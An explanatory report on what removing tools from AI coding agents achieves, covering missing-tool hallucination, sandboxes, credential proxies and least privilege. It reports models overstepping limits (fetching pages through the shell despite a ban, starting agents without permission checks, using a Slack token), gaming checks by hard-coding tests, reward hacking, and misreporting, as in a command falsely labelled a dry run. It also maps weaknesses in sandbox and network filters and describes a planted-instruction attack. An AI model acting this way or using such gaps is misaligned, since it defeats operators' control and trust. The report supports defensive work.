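*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* tests whether a model abstains when it should, including in tasks with several steps. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running the leaderboard's third version, lists relevance detection as one of the test categories, in which the model has to recognise that none of the available functions fits the request.

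In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when the tool they need is missing. They chose 296 tools and wrote requests that a model could answer only with the right one. In one condition, the user asked for a tool by name and the model had no tools. In the other, the model had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted a response as a failure if the model invented a tool, often with a made-up result, or misused the irrelevant one.

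| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, after training to reason before calling tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Reasoning made the problem worse in every pair, as did training on mathematics problems, which involve no tools. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method, Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to call tools without reasoning first. Its failure rate with no tools rose to 41.4%, compared with 90.2% with reasoning.

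The model that reasoned first also became better at using real tools. Its score on part of the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. A model that is good at calling tools therefore won't necessarily admit to lacking one. An explicit instruction to use only the tools provided barely helped, reducing the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest answers reduced it to 55.8%, but also made the model worse at tasks for which it had the right tool.

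The condition with an irrelevant tool is closer to real tool removal, since operators usually take away one tool and leave others. It also produced more failures for every model. But the models tested were small, open ones answering single requests, and the rates may be very different for the large models in current agents. A harness also offers some protection, because it returns an error when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, which makes the invented call visible. The harness can't stop the model from writing a made-up result into its final answer.

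### Which tools are hard to replace well

Four properties of a tool suggest that its substitute will be poor. Only the first has direct experimental support. The other three follow mainly from what a program can and can't do.

The first is rare knowledge. The Android tools were easy to write but contained a procedure that models handle badly. Rare knowledge matters less if the agent can look it up, as the agents that lost their Linux kernel utilities could in the source code.

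A substitute that follows the right procedure can still be useless if the agent lacks the computing power to run it. Some of the Android builds took 15 minutes on a machine with 256 processor cores. If an operator removes a build tool that sends work to a machine like that, the agent can run the same build in its own small container, but it may take hours or run out of memory.

Special hardware sets a firmer limit. An agent can write software to control a microscope or a phone, but only if the device is connected to a machine the agent can use. A simulator can sometimes replace the device, for example to test whether an app starts, but the agent can't use one to find out what is on a microscope slide.

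The last property is state held elsewhere, which is information that exists only in another running system and changes over time, such as a shop's current stock. If the agent can't reach that system, it can at best work from an old copy, and its answer may look right but be out of date. The office agents did well without their tools because their shell could still reach the services that held the messages and files.

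A poor substitute harms the agent's work only if the task depends on the tool. The kernel debugger had at least two of these properties, rare knowledge and state held in a running system, yet the agents' success rate hardly changed without it.

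## Do instructions stop agents from rebuilding a tool?

An agent with a shell can often do a removed tool's job well enough, so an operator who doesn't want the job done may decide to tell the agent. Otherwise, the agent may have little evidence of what the operator wants, perhaps only the tool's absence from its list or an error message after a failed call. A written prohibition, such as "do not fetch web pages", is more explicit.

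How the operator removed the tool determines which of these signals the agent gets. If the harness never offers the tool, the model gets no sign of it. A deny rule that blocks calls by pattern returns an error only after the model tries the call. A line in the prompt reaches the model before it tries anything and can include the operator's reasons.

### What can an agent infer from a missing tool?

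There is a good case that an agent should infer nothing from a missing tool. Anthropic leaves two search tools out of Claude Code because it expects the model to use the shell to search, and mini-swe-agent provides only a shell. An agent that treated every missing tool as a ban could do almost no work in either harness. It would also have to refuse the user who supplied a spreadsheet and wanted its orders counted. And if the harness never offered the tool, the model has no evidence that anyone decided anything about it.

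On the other hand, people usually get access because someone decided to grant it. A new employee without a key to the archive doesn't break in on the assumption that someone forgot to provide one. Web access is so common in coding agents that its absence suggests someone chose to leave it out. If the tool disappears halfway through a session, its absence suggests this more strongly, because the conversation still contains the agent's earlier calls to it.

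The cost of guessing wrong can settle many of these cases. Let *d* be the probability that the operator left the tool out on purpose, *L* the harm done if the agent overrides that decision, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when:

*d* × *L* > *c*

This rule is original analysis, not a published result. In the spreadsheet case, *L* is close to zero, so the agent can go ahead. When Claude Opus 4.6 had no tool for searching Anthropic's knowledge base and used a Slack token instead, *L* included a public message under an employee's name. The model should have asked first, even if it thought a deliberate restriction was unlikely. If nobody is available to answer, the agent can finish the rest of the work and report the gap, which keeps *c* low.

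An agent may estimate *d* or *L* badly. The operator can remove most of the doubt by stating in the prompt that the omission is deliberate.

### Refused calls

An error message shows that something blocked the call, but often not why. The cause may be a deliberate rule, a badly configured machine or an outage. Sometimes the refusal is a mistake. Anthropic describes how an automated check on pull requests wrongly blocked an early version of Claude Opus 5. The model tried to find what had triggered the check so that it could work around it. The model was right that the block was a mistake, but it should have reported the mistake and left the decision to a person.

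An agent may look for a way around a refusal even when the refusal is clearly about permissions. After Claude Code refused to let an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview start a second agent without permission checks, the model found another way to avoid needing a person's approval. Anthropic saw models start agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In a milder form of this behavior, the final model kept trying to get past obstacles when it should have waited for a person. This was common enough to be the clearest theme in staff feedback on that model.

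The harness's refusal message could include a statement that the block is deliberate and an instruction for what the agent should do next. The model would then read that instruction right after being blocked, when it is relevant.

### Written prohibitions

Two of the experiments described earlier suggest that agents mostly obey a ban on a tool. Codex CLI almost stopped using its structured editing tool when Yang and colleagues told it to, and the agents that Pu and colleagues tested did not use the banned kernel utilities. In both experiments the agents could still finish the task by a permitted route, so they gave up little by obeying.

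The closest published case of an agent rebuilding a tool despite a written ban involves a near-final version of Opus 5, whose WebFetch tool couldn't open a website. The system prompt told the model not to fetch web addresses through the shell, and to inform the user and suggest alternatives if its web tools couldn't retrieve something. The model fetched the page through the shell anyway. According to Anthropic, the model first called the rule unambiguous in its reasoning text. It then argued that this reading was absurd, because it would put every page that depends on JavaScript out of reach, and settled on a narrower one. It didn't tell the user that it had broken the rule.

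In this case the tool had failed rather than been removed, but the agent was in the same position. It lacked a function that its shell could supply, and it had been told not to use the shell for that purpose. Anthropic reports at least one such instance but gives no separate rate.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 switched on a setting to use a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way, although the setting's name warned that anyone who used it for something else would be fired. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had instructions to take only read-only actions, but could get the information it needed only by posting a comment on GitHub. It tried to post one and falsely labelled the command a dry run. When the system denied the command, the model claimed it had been an accident. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour of this sort in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, and no clear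 instance in the final model.

Better wording can close some of these gaps. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a customer service test in which the model found an indirect way to make a change that the policy didn't allow directly. The behaviour stopped when the policy included a statement that it was meant to prevent the change by any path. Operators who remove a tool can likewise prohibit what the tool does. For example, "do not read outside web pages by any means" also rules out downloading a page with a script, which "do not use WebFetch" leaves open. But the Opus 5 case shows that a model can sometimes argue its way around a rule that explicitly covers the substitute.

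### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

These incidents show that agents sometimes ignore instructions, but not how much difference an instruction makes. Anthropic has measured that for a related behaviour, cheating on coding problems. For the Opus 4.6 system card, it gave its models problems that it had made impossible to solve. Each run continued until the model gave up or cheated, and a classifier identified the runs with cheating. One way to cheat is to hard-code the tests, which means writing the expected answers into the program so that it passes without solving the problem.

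Anthropic ran the test with minimal instructions and again with a prompt against cheating. In that prompt, Anthropic asked the model for a general solution, ruled out hard-coding, and told the model to report if the task was infeasible or a test was wrong. Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of runs with minimal instructions and 23% with the prompt. Opus 4.5 cheated in 55% and 35%, respectively.

The test measures shortcuts on impossible tasks and does not involve tool removal. A hard-coded answer is also worse than most substitutes for a removed tool, because it only looks like a solution, while a script that fetches a page does fetch it. In both situations, though, the intended method has failed and the model must either report this or find another way to finish. The results are therefore better evidence of how a prompt affects behavior than of how often agents rebuild tools.

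Whether a task is impossible seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic also gave the models difficult coding problems on which earlier models had often cheated, and neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 cheated on any of them. Those problems came from the same pool as Anthropic's training tasks, so the models may have learned not to cheat on that kind of problem in particular.

Anthropic repeated the impossible tasks for later models. It tested Mythos Preview in a harness with tools similar to Claude Code's and reports lower rates than for all its previous models, both with and without the prompt against cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary, gives the rates in Anthropic's chart as 37.5% and 20%. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces a table that adds Opus 4.7 and gives new figures for older models. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the rate without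 the prompt and the second is the rate with it.

| Model | Opus 4.6 card | Opus 4.7 card, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 23% | |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% → 20% | |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% → 35% | 45% → 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% → 23% | 45% → 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | | 40% → 27.5% |
| Mythos Preview | | 37.5% → 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | | 45% → 12.5% |

The prompt reduced cheating in every row, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Opus 4.6 responded better to the prompt than Opus 4.5 in the Opus 4.6 card but worse in the later figures, although neither model had changed. A change in the test or chance could explain the reversal. Allowing for rounding, all the rates are consistent with 40 runs per model and condition. If so, Opus 4.6 cheated with the prompt in 9 runs in the card and 15 in the later figures, and chance could easily produce that difference. The gap between those 15 runs and the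 5 for Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by chance.

Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes Anthropic calling Opus 4.7 its most steerable model to date with this prompt. Without the prompt, it cheated as often as Opus 4.6. If the same is true of tool removal, newer models may respond better to a clear instruction without being more cautious when they don't get one.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has no section on this test, so the trend is hard to follow any further. Earlier results aren't a firm baseline either, because Anthropic had to correct the figures for a similar test in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.

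Even the best result leaves a considerable risk for an operator whose agent often gets stuck. An agent that cheats on 12.5% of impossible tasks has about a 74% chance of cheating on at least one of ten (1 − 0.875¹⁰), assuming the tasks are independent.

Results are better in ordinary coding work. Anthropic tested its models on more than 100 realistic scenarios, with and without a prompt that told them to stop and ask when something was unclear and to report failures rather than work around them. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on instruction following even without the prompt. With the prompt, it almost always avoided irreversible operations. The model did occasionally put its own judgement first. For example, it declined to run a user's editing command and rewrote several files instead.

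### Why an instruction to report might work

A common explanation for this behaviour starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader checks only whether the task is complete, an honest report that a tool is missing scores the same as any other failure.

Suppose completing the task earns a reward of 1, honestly reporting the problem earns *r*, and a workaround succeeds with probability *w*. The agent does better by attempting the workaround whenever *w* > *r*. When *r* is zero, even a slim chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. A bare prohibition leaves the agent with no way to succeed. An instruction to report the problem and stop provides a way, which amounts to raising *r*. This calculation leaves out penalties for breaking rules, which would also make a workaround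 less attractive.

The explanation fits the evidence fairly well. Agents obeyed bans on tools when they could finish the task another way, and the prompt that reduced cheating on impossible tasks asked the model to report such tasks. In a 2026 test, coding agents often completed tasks despite a lock on a file they needed to change, and reliably stopped only when told to stop and report.

There are also signs of this in training. Mythos Preview tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes, and in about 0.01% it succeeded and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on the task. Anthropic calls this a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. When Opus 5 broke the rule about web pages, Anthropic examined the model with a tool that translates its internal activity into text. The output suggested that the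 model was considering how a grader would see its actions, although it wasn't in training at the time, and that it had some awareness that the actions were deceptive. If so, the model hadn't simply misunderstood the rule, and a clearer one might not have helped. But such translations are indirect evidence, and this is one case.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* comes closer to an experiment. It describes Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers trained to reward hack. Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and the version they started from never did, so the researchers consider reward hacking a plausible cause. They also warn that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate when a model is trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The comparison between the two models supports the idea that the behaviour rewarded in training can affect how a model treats limits elsewhere, but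 it doesn't show that ordinary rewards for finishing tasks lead agents to rebuild tools.

Other explanations are possible. Models learn from a great deal of writing in which programmers improvise around missing software, and may copy them. Models also sometimes do more than a user asked without being rewarded for it. In one training episode that received no reward, a user asked Opus 5 only to explain its code, and the model considered asking permission to fix a bug but fixed it without asking.

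The advice about wording is also uncertain. Anthropic's prompt against cheating combined a request to report problems with a ban on hard-coding, so we can't tell from its results which part worked. A similar prompt failed with Opus 4.6 in the graphical-interface test, where *Reward Hacking* reports a rate of 24.0% without the prompt and 31.6% with it. In the Opus 5 case, the rule already included an instruction to inform the user, but the model didn't take this approved way to finish.

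A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one is rewarded for honest reports, and then remove a tool that both need. Until someone publishes such a test, the training explanation is plausible, but most of the support for it is indirect. An operator can still act on it with little effort by stating which effect is off limits, that the restriction is deliberate, and that a report of what the agent couldn't do counts as a good result. If a single breach would be serious, the operator also needs limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

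### Do newer models stay within stated limits?

Recent models still sometimes ignore explicit constraints, and a model can improve overall without getting better at following them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was its best-aligned model so far on its automated audit, and that reckless behaviour had fallen significantly. But Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 did, and about as often as Opus 4.8.

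Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training also found that the model often did more than users had asked, especially on coding tasks, where it added fixes, tests and new files. In every episode the reviewers read in full, it disclosed these additions, though sometimes only partly. An operator can correct an addition that the agent reports, but the user in the web page case had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

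Like Anthropic, OpenAI has seen such behaviour. It monitors the coding agents it uses internally and reports that they are sometimes too eager to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal. That description covers restrictions in general, so it doesn't show how often those agents would rebuild a missing tool.

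## Which restrictions hold while the agent keeps a shell?

An operator who can't count on an agent's cooperation has to rely on limits that software enforces. Some of these limits check the name of a tool or the text of a command. Others check what a program does, such as which file it opens, which machine it contacts or which credential it presents. An agent with a shell can get past the first kind by switching to another program, but the second kind applies to that program too.

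Suppose an operator wants to keep a coding agent from reading `clients.csv`, a file outside the project folder. The agent could open it with its file tool, an ordinary shell program, a script or a spreadsheet library. A rule that blocks only one of these leaves the others available. But they all have to open the file through the operating system, which can refuse the request whichever program makes it.

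If an operator tries to protect a file by blocking a list of programs, the file is protected if and only if the list includes every program that could read it. An agent with a shell can write or install another such program after the operator has finished the list. A check on opening the file doesn't depend on a list of programs, so it covers new ones too.

The operator still has to specify correctly which effect to restrict, usually by naming a folder or a host. A ban on reading one folder doesn't protect copies of its files in other folders. Claude Opus 4.6 questioned a Slack bot that had access to Anthropic's knowledge base, and a network allowlist that included Slack would have let the message through.

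### What command patterns catch

A pattern rule such as `Bash(git push *)` compares text. Before checking a shell command against such a rule, Claude Code splits compound commands and strips a fixed set of wrappers, which are small programs that run another program, for example with a time limit. In Manual mode, it also asks for approval when a command is longer than 10,000 characters.

Even so, a rule can miss the same program in another form, so Anthropic says a shell rule is not a security boundary around a program. It also says patterns are fragile when they try to constrain a command's arguments, such as the site a download program may contact.

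A short list of allowed commands is safer than a long list of forbidden ones, because a missed match matters more in a deny rule than in an allow rule. When an allow rule misses a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary prompt. If a deny rule misses a harmful command, the operator's other rules and the permission mode determine whether it runs, and in the mode that skips prompts there may be nothing left to stop it.

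An allow rule may approve more than the operator intends. Some programs exist to run other programs, and a broad rule for one of them approves whatever it runs. Anthropic advises operators to include the inner command in rules for these programs. A rule that allows Python with any arguments likewise approves every script the agent might write.

Pattern rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes. Under one of Anthropic's sample configurations, an agent can commit to git and run npm scripts without a permission prompt, but Claude Code blocks any command that starts with `git push`. This rule is enough to stop an agent that pushes its work out of habit.

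### How an operating-system sandbox works

Claude Code applies its permission rules before a command runs, mainly by looking at the command's text. A sandbox limits the running program, so the limit holds even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests (Anthropic, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*).

The sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, enforces file and network limits on the commands that Codex runs on a user's computer (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). Claude Code's sandbox works in much the same way.

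The harness has a policy that lists the folders commands may write to, any folders they may not read, and the hosts they may contact. When the model issues a shell command, the harness has the operating system run it under that policy. On macOS, both harnesses use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the system. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command a restricted view of the machine.

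Suppose the command runs a Python script that tries to save a report in the user's home folder, outside the project. When the script tries to open the file for writing, the operating system returns an error because the policy doesn't allow it. Neither the harness nor a person has to read the script to work out what it would do.

The sandbox can block the process's network access completely or send its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests. The proxy forwards a request only if the requested host is on the allowlist.

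Child processes, which are programs started by other programs, inherit the sandbox's limits. If a shell starts Python, Python starts an installer, and the installer runs a package's setup script, the same policy applies to all of them. The sandbox is therefore effective against substitutes, whether the agent uses a standard program, its own script or a library it just installed.

Codex and Claude Code have similar but not identical default settings, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's sandbox documentation.

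| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone enables it | On |
| Writing files | Working directory only | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected ones such as `.git` |
| Reading files | Whole computer, except certain denied folders | Almost anywhere |
| Network access for commands | No host approved in advance; the user decides at the first request to each | Off |

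Both harnesses also protect their own settings, because a command that could change them could loosen its own restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings files, and Codex makes its `.codex` folder read-only within the workspace.

The broad read access includes files that hold keys. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can by default read the folders where people usually keep login keys and cloud credentials, and Bolin also names readable key files as a drawback. Claude Code's sandboxed commands also inherit environment variables (named settings that programs pass to one another) from the program that started them, and these may contain credentials. The sandbox's default settings therefore limit where the agent can send a credential but don't prevent it from finding one.

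Codex's network settings can also mislead an operator. Turning on network access gives commands unrestricted outgoing connections. To limit them to certain hosts, the operator has to turn on a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. Once the proxy is on, it blocks every outside host until the operator lists some.

### Two network limits on Windows

OpenAI had to build its own sandbox for Windows because Windows has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The first version's network limit depended on how programs normally behave. Wiesen describes that version and its replacement in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

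File writes were easier to restrict. From the start, the engineers limited the writes themselves, whatever tool the agent used to make them. They created a special identity for the sandbox and gave it write access only to the workspace and any other folders the user chose. Windows then checked each write twice, once against the user's own permissions and once against the sandbox's.

The network was harder to restrict because firewall rules generally require administrator rights, and the engineers wanted a sandbox that worked without them. Instead, they changed settings that many programs check before connecting, so that traffic didn't reach its destination. They also put substitutes for some connection programs where the system would find them before the real ones.

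This stopped much ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory". A program that didn't consult those settings could still connect. Wiesen points out that plenty of well-intentioned software, as well as hostile code, would connect without consulting them.

The engineers then turned to Windows Firewall to block all outgoing connections from sandboxed commands. A rule for the Codex program would not have covered the Git and Python processes it starts, and a rule for Python would have blocked Python everywhere on the computer.

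OpenAI created two local user accounts, one for commands with network access and one for commands without it. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account, whatever program makes them. But the setup needs administrator rights, and it has to grant the new accounts access to commonly used folders because they can't read everything the real user can. OpenAI's documentation lists this setup as one of two options, so an operator on Windows should check which one is active.

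### What the limits cost

With the network off, an agent can't download a library that its task requires. Bolin lists blocked dependency downloads among the drawbacks of Codex's defaults. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex reduces this problem with a setup phase that has network access and installs the dependencies the user specified. The agent then works offline by default, so it still can't download a package that nobody anticipated.

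Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Docker, which runs software in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS some command-line programs for cloud services fail when they try to verify a secure connection. Anthropic advises excluding such programs from the sandbox. Claude Code identifies these exclusions by command, so for these programs the operator again relies on a name. Docker can also do a lot on the machine where it runs. A company can lock most of the sandbox settings for its staff, but a developer can always add exclusions.

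If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for approval to run it again outside, though an operator can turn this option off. Willison (2026) argues in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that constant approval requests lead people to approve everything without thinking. A sandbox that needs frequent exceptions could bring that problem back.

A more serious problem is that the sandbox may not be running. If it can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. GitLab's agent platform, which uses Anthropic's sandbox software, also continues the job by default, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log.

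Both companies offer a setting that stops the work if the sandbox is missing. GitLab's setting checks whether the job contains the sandbox program, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image or setup script. An operator therefore has to check both that the sandbox is configured and that it is active.

An allowlist can also let an agent reach services that aren't on it. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a listed service gains that service's connections too. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face indirectly through a package service.

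Anthropic and OpenAI both admit limits in their network filters. Anthropic's built-in proxy relies on the host name that a program supplies and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that data could leave through a broadly allowed site such as GitHub, and that a program may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list. It recommends that operators who need a stronger guarantee use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. OpenAI's Codex checks where a host name leads, which OpenAI says reduces the risk of a misleading address but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI recommends that operators who face that threat add controls at a lower level of the network.

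File and network limits also depend on each other. If an agent can contact any host, it can send out every file it can read. If it can write anywhere, it may be able to change the system in ways that give it network access.

### When the tools are outside the sandbox

An operator can leave a gap by removing a tool but leaving the shell open, or by restricting the shell but overlooking the other tools. For example, Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks, which according to Anthropic all run directly on the user's computer.

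In the `clients.csv` example, the operator could add the file to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths. This would stop any script from opening it, but not Claude Code's Read tool. A permission rule that denies reading the file would stop both when the sandbox is on, because Claude Code applies the rule to its file tools and also adds the path to the sandbox policy.

The sandbox's allowlist doesn't govern WebFetch, so an operator who wants to keep out text from outside websites has to restrict that tool separately. In Codex, commands have no network access by default, but the agent can still search the web. Search normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to malicious text but doesn't eliminate it. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, search switches to live results by default.

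In its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets commands reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A separate rule restricts web search to the index.

Computer use is another exception. When Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, and Anthropic relies on a permission prompt for each application. If the user approves a terminal, commands typed there presumably run outside the shell sandbox.

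Instead of writing a separate rule for every tool, an operator can put the whole harness inside one boundary. Anthropic offers a program that applies the same operating-system limits to the entire Claude Code process, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. A container also encloses the whole process, and a virtual machine is the strongest of these options because it adds a separate operating-system kernel. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't sufficient when nobody is watching the agent.

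However, the outer boundary has to allow what the harness needs. Claude Code must be able to contact the model provider and write to its own configuration folders. Anthropic warns that if a session can write to certain files there, it can leave behind hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run without a sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. The operator has to block those files individually.

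On Linux, the program that wraps the whole process protects only the sensitive files it identifies at launch. It doesn't cover those the session creates later, so Anthropic advises operators to review them after an unattended run.

Willison describes a different arrangement, in which the harness sends its commands to a separate Linux machine, usually a virtual one on the same computer. The company Prime Radiant has released three prototypes of it. Commands can access only the folders that the user shares with that machine, and they have no network access unless the user allows specific hosts. They can't modify the harness, which runs outside that machine, unless the user shares its files.

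In Willison's example with Pi, an open coding agent, the user also turns off Pi's built-in tools and replaces them with ones that work through the sandbox. Removing the built-in tools is useful here because the sandbox doesn't cover them, and the file tools could presumably still access the rest of the computer.

### Credentials that the agent can use but not read

Many tasks need a credential, but the agent doesn't have to hold it. In Willison's prototypes, a command sends a request to an approved host, and a proxy adds the API key before passing the request on. The service receives a valid key, but the key is never in the sandbox, so a search of every file and environment variable there would not find it.

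In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the sandbox and gives the sandbox a more limited credential for working with repositories. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. That is simpler, but the agent can't use a service that needs one of those secrets.

Adding a key at the proxy prevents the agent from copying the key or using it from another machine, but doesn't necessarily limit what the agent does with the service. If the shop removes its refund tool, which had a $100 limit, but the proxy adds the payment key to every request from the sandbox, the agent can still request a $500 refund from the payment company. To prevent this, the shop needs a proxy that checks the type of each request and the refund amount, or a payment account that enforces the limit.

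A key with narrow permissions helps for the same reason. If the agent only has to read support tickets, the proxy should add a key that can't close them. An operator also has to look for other copies of the key, because a proxy is little use if the same key is in a file that the sandbox can read.

A proxy can restore part of the record that an operator loses when an agent stops using a named tool. Willison's prototypes log network requests, so the operator can see that the sandbox contacted a service, whichever program made the request. The log may still not show why the agent made the request.

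### Reviewers at the boundary

A sandbox applies fixed rules, but some actions are acceptable in one task and harmful in another. An operator can use a reviewer to judge each request for such an action in context.

Codex can send approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. This agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, and calls that would change something through a connected app, so one policy covers actions that reach the harness by several routes. It checks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. It refuses anything it rates a critical risk, and allows a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

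OpenAI limits the reviewer to actions that already need approval. A script that stays inside the sandbox gets no extra review, even if it overwrites the user's work in the project folder. If the sandbox policy is too permissive, fewer actions reach the reviewer.

Anthropic describes the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary. A reviewer can misjudge a request, or a script may do more than it appears to. Willison thinks both companies' reviewers work well, but notes that a sandbox doesn't depend on any model's judgement. He thinks this matters especially for smaller models, which make more mistakes and more easily follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

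### Restrictions compared

In the table, we assume that each restriction is the only one in place, works as intended and covers every process the agent starts from the shell. The agent keeps a shell in every row except the last.

| Restriction | Scripts the agent writes | Installed libraries | Direct web calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool removed | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Command pattern | Blocks matching commands, but doesn't control what a running script does | Blocks matching install commands, but not libraries already on the machine | Blocks matching commands, but not the same request from another program |
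| File limit | Scripts can open only permitted files | The same limit applies to library code, and installs can write only to permitted folders | No limit on destinations, but a request can include only files the agent may read |
| Network allowlist | Scripts run, but can contact only listed hosts | Downloads come only from listed hosts; libraries already on the machine still work | Only listed hosts are reachable, along with anything they pass on |
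| Withheld credential | Local work is unaffected; services that require the credential refuse access | Same as for scripts | Open services still answer; services that require the credential refuse |
| No shell | The agent can write a script but not run it, unless another tool runs code | The agent can't install or run a library, unless another tool does so | Possible only through the remaining networked tools |

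## What does tool removal achieve as a safety control, and how can it be tested?

Removing a tool does not strictly limit what an agent with a shell can do, but it can make harm less likely. For example, an agent that would have deleted the wrong file by mistake may not do so if it has no file-deletion tool, even though it could delete the file with a shell command.

### Least privilege and the privileges that remain

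The case for removing tools rests on the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Following it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. By this principle, an agent that summarises support tickets should not have a tool for closing them, even if nobody expects it to misuse the tool.

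The principle of least privilege concerns everything a program may do, and a list of tools covers only part of that. In the glossary of their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and its domain as the set of objects it can currently access directly. A coding agent's shell usually runs under the user's account, so that account is the principal. Removing the agent's file editor doesn't change which files the account may write, so the domain stays the same.

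Least privilege supports removing a tool only if the remaining tools don't grant the same privilege, and they often do. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) analysed one coding-agent session in which the shell could still produce five of ten kinds of effect after the other tools for producing them were removed.

Besides least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. A harness that checks calls to its file tools, but not the files that a script opens, doesn't meet this standard. They also recommend basing access on permission instead of exclusion, because a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to allow access, and nobody may notice it in normal use. Denying one tool by name is an exclusion. Offering the agent only a short list of approved tools is closer to what they recommend, provided that the list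 doesn't include an unrestricted shell.

### Accidents and planted instructions

An agent may pick a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this habit and tries two remedies. The first is an instruction to prefer tools with fewer privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up, and the second is further training to use the powerful tool only as a last resort. An operator who knows that the job never requires the powerful tool can remove it instead of relying on the agent to choose well. An agent that would have picked the tool out of carelessness probably won't bother to rebuild it, but an agent that is stuck without it has more reason to try.

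Removal can also protect against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the agent reads. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer (2026) argues that a high-risk tool the agent can see but doesn't need gives the attacker more to exploit.

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) estimated how much a separate tool list for each task would help. The estimate used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles things like email, calendars and bank accounts while attackers plant instructions in what it reads. In one task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email the attacker. Before the agent read anything, another model had listed the tools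 the task needed, which were only calendar and contact lookups. Checking the agent's tool calls against that list would have blocked the email.

The attacks succeeded in 45.7% of the recorded runs on the test tasks. Shavit's full audit, which also checks the arguments and order of calls, reduced this to an estimated 3.3%, and the tool list provided most of the protection. A simpler defence that comes with AgentDojo has a model choose the tools for each task. With this defence, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent did no worse at ordinary tasks.

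These figures are good evidence for short tool lists, but not for removing tools from an agent with a shell, because AgentDojo's agents don't have one. Shavit also assumed that an agent whose call is blocked finds no other route, a much less safe assumption for a coding agent. The recorded agent ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the trial couldn't show whether the audit helps.

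Short tool lists can also disrupt harmless tasks, because any list drawn up in advance can omit something that a task turns out to need. The full audit flagged 40% of the harmless tasks, mostly because it also restricted the order of calls. The tool list alone was less disruptive.

Removing some tools also does not prevent misuse of the ones that remain. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term within-tool hijacking for cases where an attacker chooses an argument passed to an allowed tool. For example, an agent that has to send email can send it to the wrong person. The shell is an extreme case, because its argument can be any program.

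Removing a tool also records the operator's decision. Someone who reads the settings can see that the agent wasn't supposed to fetch web pages, so a web request from that session stands out. This helps people more than the agent, which may see no sign of the decision.

### What happens to the checks and the log

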